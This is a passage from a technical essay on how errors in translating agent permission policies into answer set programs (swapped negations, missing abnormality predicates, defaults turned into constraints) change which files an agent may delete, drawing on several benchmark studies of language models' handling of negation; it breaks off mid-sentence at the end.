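Closing rules for facts are easier to overlook. Adding `-held(F) :- temp(F), not held(F).` to the original program makes it derive `-held(d)`, so rule 3 no longer applies to d and the agent is allowed to delete it. This gives the same verdicts as removing both negations from rule 3, but rule 3 itself is unchanged, so a reviewer who compares it with the policy will find nothing wrong. The opposite closing rule, `held(F) :- temp(F), not -held(F).`, treats files whose hold status is unknown as held and makes d prohibited. The first rule is right for an office that records every hold on the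 day it is issued, and the second for one that must clear each file before deletion.

### Why English hides the choice

In the sentence "The agent may delete temporary files that are not under hold," the phrase "not under hold" can mean that someone has checked the file and found it free, which calls for `-held(F)`, or that no hold is on record, which calls for `not held(F)`. The person who wrote it may never have had to choose, because the two readings differ only for files whose status is unknown, such as d.

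English can mark the difference, but only with phrases that people seldom put in policies, so a model translating an ordinary policy usually can't rely on them. Ren and colleagues had to use such phrases when they turned the ASP programs in their benchmark into text. They rendered `-p` as "p is explicitly false", `not p` as "there is no evidence that p is true", and `not -p` as "there is no evidence that p is explicitly false".

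The word "unless" is a better clue. In "the agent may delete the file unless it is on hold", a reader would usually expect the permission to stand until someone establishes a hold, which suggests default negation. Lawyers treat this as a question about the burden of proof. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) describes an agent that sometimes misplaced this burden when formalising the EU's data protection regulation. One of its rules established that none of the exceptions in Article 9, on sensitive personal data, applied. The rule listed eight negative conditions, such as the absence of a vital interest or of a research purpose, and required a fact for each one. The agent left the rule format's separate field for exceptions empty.

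The legal outcome was still correct because the extracted facts happened to include all eight negative statements. A swap like this can therefore pass tests. If one of those facts had been missing, the rule would not have applied, and the program could not have concluded that there was no exception. Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, so a missing fact could plausibly remove a prohibition. This is an inference, since the effect depends on how the other rules used the conclusion.

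Negation is even harder when it applies to a whole conditional. For *Catch the Platypus!* (*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language*, 2025), Steffes and Sasdelli wrote four short dialogues in which one speaker proposes an "if ... then" statement and the other says no. They asked GPT-5, Llama 3.3 and LogicLinguist, a specialised tool built on GPT-4o, to translate each dialogue into propositional logic. They used a simple prompt requesting only the formulas and an extended one with an added instruction to pay special attention to negated implications and check them carefully.

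The second speaker's "no" means something different from one dialogue to the next:

| Proposed statement | What "no" means | Correct formula | Correct, simple prompt | Correct, extended prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Bob writes Eve a poem, Eve will be happy | Eve will not be happy | P → ¬Q | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| If the client was at the crime scene, he is guilty | the inference is not accepted | none needed | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
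| If Tweety is a bird, it can fly | Tweety is a bird and cannot fly | ¬(P → Q) | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| If a platypus is a mammal, it cannot lay eggs | it is a mammal and lays eggs | ¬(P → ¬Q) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The error on the crime-scene dialogue is the closest to confusing ASP's two negations. An attorney asks whether being at the scene implies guilt, and the judge says no. All three models wrote ¬(P → Q) under both prompts, where P is being at the scene and Q is being guilty. In propositional logic, P → Q is false only if P is true and Q is false, so the formula means the client was at the scene and is innocent. The judge only declined to infer guilt, which in ASP supports `not guilty` but not `-guilty`.

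The result needs careful interpretation because propositional logic has no operator for "not established". According to Steffes and Sasdelli, the correct formula, if one is written at all, is always true and adds nothing to the argument. GPT-5 and LogicLinguist produced the wrong formula even though their answers included the point that the judge's reply would not let the attorney conclude innocence. A target language with two negations might have helped them. The experiment is also very small, with four dialogues and 24 answers, half of them correct. It is a good illustration of the problem but weak evidence of how often it occurs in longer texts. The extended prompt raised the number of correct answers from four to eight, though it contained nothing specific to the dialogues.

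### Whether models follow a stated reading of "not"

Even default negation has more than one definition, and the definitions disagree about programs with loops. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested whether language models can apply a definition that the prompt names. Their benchmark, NAF-Bench, uses four:

- Under Prolog's procedure, known as SLDNF, `not p` succeeds if an attempt to prove p fails. In a loop, the attempt may never end.
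- The well-founded semantics gives each atom one of three values, true, false or undefined. Atoms that depend on an unresolved loop through `not` can be undefined.
- Credulous reasoning is clingo's "brave" option, for which one answer set is enough.
- Skeptical reasoning is the "cautious" option, for which all answer sets must agree.

One of their examples gets a different answer under each:

```
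a :- b.
b :- not c.
c :- not d.
d :- not b.
```

If an answer set contains b, it can't contain c, because b's only rule needs `not c`. But c is absent only if d is present, and d requires b to be absent, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that b is absent fails in a similar way, so there is no answer set. Under credulous reasoning, a is therefore not true, since no answer set contains it, while under skeptical reasoning it is true, since no answer set lacks it. The well-founded semantics makes a undefined, and Prolog's procedure never finishes.

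Bao and colleagues generated 120 such programs and computed the correct answers with solvers. In 30 of them, all four definitions agree because the query doesn't depend on a loop. The other 90 contain loops on which the definitions disagree. Templates turned each program into English sentences, and each model answered the same query five times, once per definition and once with no definition named. These are the percentages of correct answers when the prompt named one:

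| Model | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 98 | 81 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72 | 61 | 74 | 59 |
| Llama3-8B | 62 | 67 | 36 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72 | 64 | 31 | 43 |

The three open models at the bottom scored between 31 and 74%. They are older and much smaller than current frontier models, so the gap doesn't show that open models are generally weak at this. For two of them, the difficulty lies in the choice of definition. Llama3-8B scored 78% and DeepSeek-R1 81% on programs where all four definitions agree, but both scored between 30 and 52% on the rest, which are about the same size. In a separate test, making programs larger had no consistent effect.

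Some of the correct answers were luck. On programs without an answer set, Qwen2.5-coder got 23 of 30 skeptical answers right and Llama3-8B got 25. "Yes" is correct for these programs only because there are no answer sets to check, but a model that follows the rules forward and misses the loop also answers "yes". When asked to reason credulously about the same programs, the two models got 3 and 2 right. A search of their written reasoning found that only one of the 48 correct skeptical answers stated the real reason.

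The errors on undefined atoms resemble the confusion between `not p` and `-p`. In its wrong answers, o4-mini typically identified a loop as undefined but then treated the undefined atom as false. Llama3-8B gave a definite yes or no for 74% of undefined queries, and DeepSeek-R1 for 71%. DeepSeek-R1 probably reasoned better than its score suggests, because about 80% of its reasoning traces on these queries reached "undefined", but it often failed to give that answer.

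When no definition was named, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on all 120 programs. They gave a definite answer if at least one answer set existed and all answer sets agreed, and otherwise said the answer could not be determined. This policy matches none of the four definitions. It is sensible for permissions, but a model that reads rules this way will disagree with a solver running in brave mode, and its user may not know why.

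Rule order does not affect the correct answer in these programs. Bao and colleagues put the rules in four different orders and counted how often a model's answer changed. It changed in 54 to 67% of cases for the open models, 15% for o4-mini, 1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Changing the vocabulary, such as using a story about alarms instead of one about audits, changed the open models' answers in 23 to 41% of cases.

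The open models did much better when they only had to translate. In a separate test with 44 programs under the well-founded semantics, each model either answered directly or wrote a logic program for a solver to evaluate. Counting only responses with a usable answer, accuracy rose from 59 to 95% for Qwen2.5-coder, from 49 to 74% for Llama3-8B and from 62 to 89% for DeepSeek-R1. If unusable responses count as wrong, DeepSeek-R1 went from 45 to 77%; six of its 44 translations could not be parsed. Asking the models to state each atom's value before answering helped less, raising accuracy by 7 to 23 points.

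This supports having a model write the rules and a solver apply them, but it is weak evidence that models choose the right negation when they write. NAF-Bench leaves out strong negation, so no model could confuse it with default negation. The benchmark mainly tests whether a model can apply rules that it reads. Even in the translation test, the prompt specified how to write negation: "P unless Q" had to become a rule with `not q`, and "X if and only if not Y" had to become `x :- not y`. The English sentences also came from templates, which removes most of the ambiguity that a real policy would have. The perfect scores of the two frontier models therefore rule out one explanation for a swapped negation, that such models can't apply `not` correctly in programs of this size, but they don't show how the same models would translate "not under hold".

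Some evidence also suggests that models fall back on a familiar definition. *PrologMCP* (2026) tested models that could call a Prolog system, on a dataset with an unusual definition of negation, in which "not p" depends only on the facts given at the start, not on conclusions derived later. In one case, the question was whether Charlie is smart. Claude correctly answered yes, but o4-mini first derived from other rules that Charlie is dull, and so answered no. That answer would be right under standard negation as failure but was wrong under the definition in the prompt. For all but one of the configurations tested, most of the remaining errors involved negation and clustered on questions where the two definitions give different answers or where the standard one loops. The sample contained only 6 questions of the first kind and 15 of the second, too few to establish the cause.

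### Programs that contain both negations

ASPBench, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, includes strong negation, alone and combined with `not`. It has 1,000 generated programs for each of three tasks: deciding whether an atom is true, false or unknown, checking a proposed answer set, and computing a complete answer set. They tested 14 models, the newest from 2025.

The first task requires a model to distinguish "false" from "not derived". The best models did this well. o3-mini scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that weights the three answers (true, false and unknown) equally, while the average was about 0.69. Models rarely confused true with false, but they often answered "unknown" when the program established one or the other. "Unknown" was the correct answer to 26.6% of the questions, but the models gave it for 47.2%. A model with this tendency that checks a policy by reading it would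 mistake real prohibitions for missing ones.

Computing a full answer set was much harder. On average, the models got it exactly right for 56.1% of programs without any negation and 19.4% of programs with negation. But only programs with negation can have loops through `not`, and models did much worse on programs with such loops, so the gap can't be attributed to models confusing the two symbols.

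Models do mix up negation in individual cases. While computing an answer set, Qwen3-14b reached a condition of the form `not p`, where p appeared nowhere in the facts. It reasoned that p could not be assumed true or false unless some rule derived it, so it did not apply the rule containing the condition. That reasoning would be correct for `-p` but is wrong for `not p`. In another case, o3-mini misquoted a rule by leaving the minus sign off its conclusion, which changed "this is not a winter sport" to "this is a winter sport", and then rejected a correct answer set.

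In the checking task, Ren and colleagues altered correct answer sets by flipping the sign of a fact, deleting a fact or adding a false one. Models misjudged 39% of the sets with a deleted fact, notably more than those with a flipped sign, so missing facts may be harder to notice. Using the wrong negation in a rule often causes a fact to go missing. In the file program, a faulty rule 3 removes `ab(d)` and adds `permitted(d)`, with no contradiction to draw attention to either change.

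All of these tasks involve reading programs that already exist. A detail of how Ren and colleagues built the benchmark suggests one way in which the swap could arise during writing. ASP solvers reject a rule as unsafe if a variable appears only in its head or under `not`, because nothing then determines which objects the variable stands for. The benchmark's generator repairs such rules by exchanging `not p` for `-p`, or `not -p` for `p`, until they pass the check. This does no harm there, since the generated rules have no intended meaning. The same repair in a policy would change it. For example, a solver would reject the first of these constructed rules and accept the other two:

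```
ab(F) :- not backed_up(F).            % rejected as unsafe
ab(F) :- temp(F), not backed_up(F).   % same meaning, for temporary files
ab(F) :- -backed_up(F).               % different meaning
```

Adding `temp(F)` preserves the exception for files with no backup record, but switching to strong negation removes it, and the agent may then delete those files. A model that revises its program until the error message disappears could choose either repair, and the solver's message doesn't indicate which one is right. No experiment described above measured how often models choose the wrong one, but *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) found slightly more programs that ran but gave wrong answers once models could revise their code.

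Successful compilation is weak evidence that negation is correct in other formal languages too. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) lists "wrong negation" among the ways a model can mistranslate a premise into Lean, a proof assistant. In that study, 87 to 99% of the models' single-pass attempts compiled. Lean's classical logic has only one kind of negation, while an ASP translator also has to decide what should follow when the records lack the relevant information.

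## Leaving out the abnormality predicate

A program can use both negations correctly and still permit too much if its default never checks for abnormal cases. In the file program, `ab` excludes files c and d from the general permission without prohibiting their deletion. Without `ab`, rule 1 would permit deleting a shared file such as c unless the program derived `-permitted(c)`, a prohibition the policy doesn't contain.

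The predicate also makes a program easy to extend. Suppose that the permission should no longer cover files that are open in another program (this and the other alterations of the file program below are constructed). One new rule is enough:

```
ab(F) :- temp(F), open(F).
```

If file a is open, it loses its permission, and rule 1 stays as it was. *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* (2018), a survey of methods for explaining answer sets, presents this approach as the usual solution to the qualification problem, which McCarthy described in 1977. A common-sense rule may have hundreds or thousands of exceptions, which may be impossible to list in advance. If every rule has an abnormality condition from the start, each later exception can be added as a separate rule.

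Circumscription, an older logic for defaults, also uses abnormality predicates, but it assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. In an example from *Know your exceptions* (2024), birds that are not abnormal fly, Tweety and Chilly are birds, and Chilly does not fly. Chilly must then be abnormal, but nothing requires Tweety to be, so Tweety flies. ASP, by contrast, derives `ab(chilly)` only if some rule has that conclusion, so an ASP default needs `not -p(X)` as a separate condition.

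### Two ways to drop the predicate

Suppose that a model leaves out only `not ab(F)`:

```
permitted(F) :- temp(F), not -permitted(F).   % 1, without ab
```

File b is still prohibited, because rule 2 derives `-permitted(b)`, which blocks rule 1 for b. Files c and d become permitted. A test that checks only whether the agent leaves the held file alone will pass.

The shortened rule has the same conditions as the allow-by-default policy, `delete(F) :- temp(F), not -permitted(F)`. Under it, every temporary file is either permitted or prohibited, so a wrapper that denies by default has no undecided files to deny. The agent deletes a, c and d, as it would under allow by default. An agent that already allowed by default behaves as before, because weak exceptions never affected it.

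Rules 3 and 4 are still in the program, which makes the omission harder to spot. The solver still derives `ab(b)`, `ab(c)` and `ab(d)`, but no rule uses them. It has no reason to warn about this, since many legitimate conclusions, including `permitted(a)`, appear in no other rule's conditions. (Misspelling `ab` in rule 1 would change the verdicts in the same way.)

A model can also reduce the default to an ordinary rule:

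```
permitted(F) :- temp(F).   % 1, with no exceptions at all
```

File b is now both permitted and prohibited, so the program has no answer set and gives no result for any file. The error causes this contradiction only when the records include a held file. If they contain only a, c and d, the program runs normally and permits all three.

Even then, the obvious repairs don't bring back the missing exceptions. Putting `not -permitted(F)` back into rule 1 removes the contradiction but still permits c and d. Deleting rule 2 also removes it, and then the agent may delete everything, including b. These are the verdicts:

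| Version | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original program | permitted | prohibited | no verdict | no verdict |
| rule 1 without `not ab(F)` | permitted | prohibited | permitted | permitted |
| rule 1 with only `temp(F)` | no answer set | no answer set | no answer set | no answer set |
| the same, with rule 2 deleted | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |

### Two readings of "unless"

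Many policies state their exceptions with "unless", as in "The agent may delete a temporary file unless it is on hold." The previous section used this word as a clue to what should happen when nobody knows whether the file is on hold. The word is a weaker clue to what a known hold does. The hold may only cancel the permission (a weak exception), or it may forbid deletion (a strong exception).

To keep this question apart from the one about missing records, assume that the list of holds is complete and that b is the only file on it. Rule 1 stays in its original form, and one of these rules replaces rules 2 and 3:

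```
ab(F)         :- temp(F), held(F).   % weak: a hold cancels the permission
-permitted(F) :- temp(F), held(F).   % strong: a hold forbids deletion
```

The last column shows what happens if someone adds the rule `permitted(F) :- temp(F), agreed(F).` and the owner of b agrees to the deletion:

| Reading | Verdict on b | Deny by default | Allow by default | If the owner agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
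| weak | no verdict | keeps | deletes | permitted |
| strong | prohibited | keeps | keeps | no answer set |

Under deny by default, the difference isn't visible until there is a second source of permission, as there was for files b and c in the original program. Under the strong reading, someone can at least see from the contradiction that two rules conflict. If the second permission were itself a default, with the condition `not -permitted(F)`, the hold would override it and b would stay prohibited.

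The same sentence can require either reading, depending on the purpose of the hold. A court order to preserve a file should remain in force even if the owner consents, so it needs the strong reading. If a hold only means that a colleague is still using the file, the weak reading may be enough.

Authors who write about exceptions don't all read such words the same way. Gao takes "she will study late in the library except on weekends" to mean that she will not study there at weekends, which is a strong exception. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* explains default negation with a rule for birds:

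```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
```

The rule means "X flies if X is a bird unless there is evidence it is a ...". For a penguin, the rule derives nothing. The program doesn't conclude that penguins can't fly, so the exception is weak.

The bird rule also shows how "unless" invites a model to leave out `ab`. If "P unless Q" simply becomes a rule for P with the condition `not q`, the policy sentence becomes:

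```
permitted(F) :- temp(F), not held(F).
```

This translation contains neither `ab` nor strong negation, and it is correct for that one sentence under the weak reading. The problem arises when the policy's next sentence adds an exception, for example that the permission does not extend to shared files. A model might translate that as `ab(F) :- temp(F), shared(F).`, which has no effect because the first rule never checks `ab`. It might instead write `-permitted(F) :- temp(F), shared(F).`, which contradicts the first rule for file c and leaves the program with no answer set.

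Prompts can encourage the short form, as the translation prompt by Bao and colleagues did. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* gave models a guide to clingo of about 2,600 tokens. The guide covers choice rules, optimisation and planning but not abnormality predicates, and lists the minus sign only as an arithmetic operator.

English has no everyday word for `ab`. Gao describes PENG (Processable English), a system that translates a restricted form of English into ASP. To state the exception for absent parents from Kahl's example, a PENG user has to write that a parent "abnormally cares about the child" if there is no evidence that the parent is not absent. Gao calls this unintuitive, and people don't write policies that way. A model encoding an ordinary policy therefore has to add the predicate itself.

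### Writing exceptions into the default

One can fairly object that a short, fixed list of exceptions doesn't need a special predicate. The conditions can go straight into the default:

```
permitted(F) :- temp(F), -held(F), not shared(F), not -permitted(F).
```

This rule can replace rules 1, 3 and 4 without changing any verdict. In the original program, a temporary file is abnormal if rule 3 or rule 4 applies to it. Neither applies when the program derives `-held(F)` and does not derive `shared(F)`, so the new rule uses those two conditions in place of `not ab(F)`. The two programs agree for every set of facts about temporary, held and shared files, provided that no other rule concludes or uses `ab`.

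The direct form may even be better for a policy that will not change, because a reviewer can see all the conditions in one place and there is no extra predicate to forget or misspell. The bird rule is likewise fine if penguins are the only exception.

The two forms give different results when someone adds an exception without rewriting the default. If file a is open and the program gains the rule `ab(F) :- temp(F), open(F).`, the original program no longer derives permission for a. The direct version still does, because its default doesn't include `ab`. Whoever adds the rule has to know which form the program uses and, with the direct form, find every default that the exception affects.

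A single `ab(F)` has the opposite weakness when several defaults share it, because an exception to one default blocks the others too. If another default lets the agent move temporary files and also checks `ab(F)`, a rule meant to stop the agent from deleting shared files also stops it from moving them. Naming the default inside the atom, as in Kahl's `ab(d(X))`, avoids this. *Transforming Prioritized Defaults and Specificity into Parallel Defaults* (2013) describes a version that gives each default its own abnormality predicate and uses explicit cancellation axioms to state which specific defaults override which general ones.

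Exceptions to exceptions cause more trouble for the direct form. The earlier exemption for released files shows why. With `ab`, it only takes the extra condition `not released(F)` in rule 4. With the direct form, the default needs a second version for released files, and it is easy to write it like this:

```
permitted(F) :- temp(F), shared(F), released(F), not -permitted(F).
```

This gives the right answer for c, which is known not to be on hold. But if d is also shared and released, the new rule permits the agent to delete it even though its hold status is unknown, because the rule doesn't repeat the condition `-held(F)`. In the version with `ab`, rule 3 still makes d abnormal.

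The number of rules can also grow quickly without `ab`. Suppose a default has three exceptions, each with an exception of its own. The default can then apply in two ways with respect to each exception, either because the exception doesn't hold or because its own exception does. Covering every combination directly takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the default, whereas `ab` requires only one default and three exception rules. Helper predicates could shorten the direct form, but they would serve the same purpose as `ab`.

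Gao gives an example in which an exception is itself cancelled. John will join BOA if it offers him a job, except that if Amazon makes an offer, he will join Amazon. If Amazon goes bankrupt, that cancels the exception. Both companies make offers and Amazon goes bankrupt, so he joins BOA. A direct translation (constructed here) gets this wrong:

```
joins(boa)    :- offer(boa), not offer(amazon).
joins(amazon) :- offer(amazon), not bankrupt(amazon).
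```

Amazon's offer still blocks the first rule even though it can no longer lead to a job, so John joins neither company. The offer should block the first rule only while the exception applies, but the condition `not offer(amazon)` doesn't check whether it does.

Models do sometimes write exceptions into a general rule. Horner and colleagues reproduce a set of defeasible-logic rules from one of their experiments, which translates the clause on closing complaints. Four rules permit the supplier to close a complaint, one if the consumer consents and the others if the supplier has complied with clause C, D or E. The last rule contains the general prohibition, marked `[F]` for "forbidden":

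```
-consentConsumer(X), -compliedWithClauseC(X),
-compliedWithClauseD(X), -compliedWithClauseE(X) => [F] closeComplaint(X)
```

Horner and colleagues say the single condition `complaint(X)` would have been enough, since the first rule already gives permission when there is consent. They present this as an example of a common problem in which rules have too many, too few or wrong conditions.

The four extra conditions can also change a verdict. Each minus sign requires proof that something is false, so the prohibition does not apply if nobody has recorded whether the consumer consented. A system that allows actions by default could then close the complaint. The prohibition would still apply if `complaint(X)` were its only condition. If the code later gained a fifth ground for closing complaints and someone added only the new permission, a complaint that met only that ground would satisfy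 the conditions of both the permission and the prohibition. The program could then prove neither, because neither rule ranks above the other.

### Missing defeaters

In defeasible logic, the closest counterpart to a missing `ab` rule is a missing defeater. The file program could look like this, with `~>` marking a defeater:

```
r1: temp(F), -held(F)  => permitted(F)
r2: temp(F), held(F)   => -permitted(F)
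r3: temp(F), shared(F) ~> -permitted(F)
```

The rules in Horner and colleagues' version of the logic have only plain or deontic literals as premises, so `not -held(F)` has no direct equivalent. Here, r1 requires `-held(F)` instead, so it doesn't apply to d, which gets no verdict, or to b, which r2 prohibits.

For file c, r1 applies and supports permission. The defeater r3 also applies, and r1 is not ranked above it, so the program cannot prove `permitted(c)`. It cannot prove `-permitted(c)` either, because a defeater never establishes a conclusion. File c therefore gets no verdict, as in the ASP program. Without r3, nothing opposes r1 and c becomes permitted, while the other three verdicts stay the same.

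Writing r3 with the ordinary arrow `=>` is a smaller mistake that is harder to notice. File c still has no verdict, because r1 and r3 now conflict and neither outranks the other. Gao calls such a conflict a rebuttal, to distinguish it from a cancellation, which only makes a default inapplicable. If r1 stopped applying, for instance because the record that c is not on hold disappeared, c would still have no verdict with the defeater, but with the ordinary rule nothing would oppose r3 and c would become prohibited.

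A model may not know that it can use a defeater. The instructions that open Horner and colleagues' final prompt explain how to mark obligations, permissions, prohibitions and negation, but don't mention defeaters or the superiority relation. Horner and colleagues also give an example of the opposite omission, but don't say whether a model wrote it. The example has the four permissions to close a complaint but not the general prohibition, so a complaint that meets none of the exceptions gets no verdict.

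### Published programs and experiments

No published study appears to include a model-written ASP program that omits the abnormality predicate in this way, so there is no estimate of how often it happens. One reason is that many published programs solve puzzles. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Generate Answer Set Programs*, Ishay, Yang and Lee (2023) had GPT-3 and GPT-4 translate logic puzzles in stages. The models extracted the objects, named the relations between them, wrote rules that generate every candidate solution, and then wrote constraints that remove the wrong ones. Programs of this kind contain no defaults, so they do not require `ab`.

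*LLMs as ASP Programmers* tested models on defaults and exceptions, and in one of the tests Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the compact guide, answered every sampled question correctly. This shows that a model can get such problems right without instructions about `ab`. But the score measures only answers, and a program with the exceptions written into its rules can give the same answers as one with `ab`. The paper's complete example program is for a puzzle about houses, not a problem about defaults and exceptions.

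Published lists of errors don't settle the question either, because they sort programs mainly by what the solver returns. *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (2025) distinguishes five types, including programs that clingo can't parse and answer sets with no answer, several answers or a wrong one. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) puts every program that runs but derives a wrong value in a single "semantic" category. A missing `ab` could have caused some of the wrong answers in either study without anyone identifying it.

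In the closest experiment, reported in *ABD*, Batzoglou (2026) gave eleven models the predicate and asked them to define it across 600 problems. Each problem contains a fixed theory with defaults and several small worlds of 9 to 12 objects, some of which break the defaults. The model has to write one formula that defines which objects are abnormal, so that the theory no longer contradicts the facts in any world. Calling every object abnormal would always work but would leave an agent with no permissions, so Batzoglou also counts how many objects the formula exempts.

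Among the strongest models whose formulas usually worked, that number was about 1 to 1.5 objects per world above a computed minimum. This may overstate the excess, because the minimum is computed with exceptions that can differ between worlds, while a model has to find one formula for all of them. On new worlds, the excess roughly doubled in two of the three versions of the task. In the third, where some facts are unknown and the formula has to work whatever they are, formulas that had worked on the original worlds often failed on new ones.

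These results suggest that models can write usable exceptions when `ab` is already in place, though the exceptions are often broader than necessary. They don't show whether a model would include `ab` when translating a policy from scratch. In Batzoglou's problems, the solver detects a missing exception because the theory then conflicts with the facts. If the file program fails to exempt c or d, however, it permits the agent to delete them, and a check for contradictions finds nothing wrong.

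## Turning a default into a hard constraint

A constraint allows no exceptions, whereas a default that lacks its abnormality condition allows too few. Constraints are tempting because they are short and close to the wording of many policies. For example, "No file on hold may be deleted" translates almost word for word into `:- delete(F), held(F).`

A constraint derives nothing and only discards answer sets. Adding a rule later cannot save an answer set that violates the constraint, unless the rule changes the answer set so that the constraint's body no longer holds.

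The file program has only one answer set, so a constraint either leaves that set unchanged or eliminates it. The constraint can't make the solver withdraw one permission and keep the rest. Constraints are more useful when a program has several answer sets. In the version where a default about recent files conflicted with rule 1, the constraint `:- permitted(F), recent(F).` would discard the answer set that permits deleting `a` and keep the one that prohibits it. The prohibition would still come from the default about recent files, not from the constraint.

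### A prohibition without a conclusion

Suppose that a model writes rule 2, which prohibits deleting files on hold, as a constraint (this and the other alterations of the file program below are constructed):

```
:- permitted(F), held(F).   % instead of rule 2
```

For b, this constraint has the same effect as leaving out rule 2. Rule 3 still makes b abnormal, so the constraint has nothing to discard, and b goes from prohibited to having no verdict. The constraint still sounds right when read aloud as "no file may be both permitted and on hold."

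An agent that allows by default treats this as leave to delete b. The constraint doesn't stop it, because the constraint concerns the atom `permitted(b)` and this agent never looks for that atom. The last two columns show what happens if the owner of b agrees to the deletion and the program has a rule that permits deletion in that case:

| Hold written as | Verdict on b | Deny by default | Allow by default | Owner's consent as an ordinary rule | Owner's consent as a default |
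|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rule 2 | prohibited | keeps | keeps | no answer set | prohibited |
| constraint | no verdict | keeps | deletes | no answer set | no answer set |

In the last column, the consent rule has the condition `not -permitted(F)`, so it doesn't apply when rule 2 derives `-permitted(F)`. With the constraint, nothing derives `-permitted(b)`, so the program derives `permitted(b)` and the constraint eliminates its only answer set.

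A model might also leave out rule 3, assuming the constraint handles holds. Rule 1 then permits b, and the constraint removes the answer set. If the records contain no held file, though, the program runs and permits the agent to delete d, whose hold status is unknown.

### A permission that becomes a requirement

The default itself can also end up as a constraint:

```
:- temp(F), not permitted(F).   % instead of rule 1
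```

This constraint discards every answer set in which some temporary file is not permitted. It doesn't make temporary files permitted, although it looks as if it does. No rule in the program derives `permitted`, so the program has no answer set if the records contain even one temporary file.

If the model keeps rule 1 and adds the constraint, the error takes longer to appear. The program still has an answer set when the records contain only ordinary files like `a`. It has none once they include a file that is on hold, shared or of unknown status, because rule 1 allows exceptions and the constraint does not.

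At least the solver reports this failure. The danger lies in the repair. A model that sees "no answer set" might give the solver a way to satisfy the constraint:

```
{permitted(F)} :- temp(F).
```

This choice rule lets the solver include or omit `permitted(F)` for each temporary file, and either choice counts as supported. The constraint then forces the solver to include it. With b in the records there is still no answer set, because rule 2 prohibits b. Without b there is exactly one answer set, which permits a, c and d. Rules 3 and 4 no longer affect any verdict, and the solver gives no warning of the error.

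Dropping the constraint but keeping the choice rule is no better. The solver can then permit or not permit each of a, c and d, which gives eight answer sets. The agent may get anywhere from zero to three permissions, depending on how the wrapper reads the answer sets.

### Constraints in a planner

Choice rules and constraints do belong together when a program has to choose actions. A simple planner for the same files could replace rules 1 to 4 with two lines:

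```
{delete(F)} :- temp(F).
:- delete(F), held(F).
```

The first line lets the solver delete any selection of temporary files, and the second discards selections that include a held file. File b is safe. File d is not, because the program can't derive `held(d)`, so the constraint never applies to it. Everything starts out allowed, and each constraint has to take something away:

| Constraints in the planner | Files it may delete | Answer sets |
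|---|---|---|
| none | a, b, c, d | 16 |
| `:- delete(F), held(F).` | a, c, d | 8 |
| `:- delete(F), not -held(F).` | a, c | 4 |
| the constraint above and `:- delete(F), shared(F).` | a | 2 |

If the planner's goal is to free as much space as possible, it will delete everything it may delete, so the version in the second row removes d every time.

Now suppose that a court orders the deletion of b despite the hold, for instance because the file contains personal data that someone has a right to have erased. The obvious addition is a rule `delete(F) :- temp(F), ordered(F).` with the fact `ordered(b)`. The program then derives `delete(b)`, the constraint discards every answer set, and the planner can't delete anything. The exception works only if someone edits the constraint:

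```
:- delete(F), held(F), not ordered(F).
```

A constraint can allow for later exceptions if its body includes the condition `not ab(hold(F))`. Each exception then needs only new rules for `ab(hold(F))`. Rule 2 of the file program has no such condition, so a permission based on the court order would contradict it too. Without the condition, both the rule and the constraint are absolute, but only the rule records a prohibition.

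Clingo also has soft constraints, written with `:~`, which penalize a violation instead of discarding the answer set. A rule with "normally" holds until a stated exception applies, but the best plan may break a soft constraint whenever doing so gains more points than the penalty takes away. Suppose that deleting a held file carries a penalty of 5 points, that the planner gains one point per gigabyte freed, and that the held file b takes up 8 gigabytes. The best plan then deletes b, although no exception applies.

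### Strict rules in defeasible logic

In defeasible logic, the corresponding mistake is to write a strict rule where the text calls for a defeasible one. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes laws for robots in a defeasible logic that allows both kinds of rule, so a translator has to choose between them each time.

Here is the hold with the court order as its exception, in the notation of the previous section:

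```
r2: temp(F), held(F)    => -permitted(F)
r4: temp(F), ordered(F) => permitted(F)
r4 > r2
```

Both rules apply to b, and r4 wins, so b is permitted. If r2 has the strict arrow `->` instead, b stays prohibited whatever the ranking, so the line `r4 > r2` has no effect, even though it appears to settle the conflict.

Making the general permission strict is more dangerous because the error is easier to miss. The earlier version had the rule `temp(F), -held(F) => permitted(F)` and a defeater that blocked it for shared files. A defeater can't block a strict rule, so c becomes permitted, while a, b and d keep their verdicts. In ASP, an absolute rule that meets an exception often leaves the program with no answer set. Here, the strict rule overrides the exception without any such failure.

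### Defaults in a language made of constraints

Some systems for controlling agents don't use ASP. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on an agent's tool calls, lists several alternatives, including one that turns policies into satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) constraints and has a solver check them at each call. An SMT solver takes a set of formulas about true-or-false values, numbers and other data, and looks for an assignment of values that makes them all true. Every formula therefore works like a constraint by ruling out assignments, and there is no default negation.

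The file program shows what goes missing. These formulas follow its rules as closely as ordinary implications allow:

```
temp(F) ∧ ¬ab(F)   → permitted(F)
temp(F) ∧ held(F)  → ¬permitted(F)
temp(F) ∧ held(F)  → ab(F)
temp(F) ∧ shared(F) → ab(F)
```

To find out whether `a` is permitted, one asks the solver for an assignment in which `permitted(a)` is true and another in which it is false. Both exist, so the answer is "unknown". The constraints don't determine whether `a` is abnormal, so the solver can set `ab(a)` to true and `permitted(a)` to false. In ASP, `not ab(a)` would hold because nothing derives `ab(a)`, and `a` would be permitted.

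One can repair this by hand. The last two formulas have to become an equivalence, so that a temporary file is abnormal if and only if it is held or shared, and the facts have to include that a, b and d are not shared. The verdicts then match those of the ASP program:

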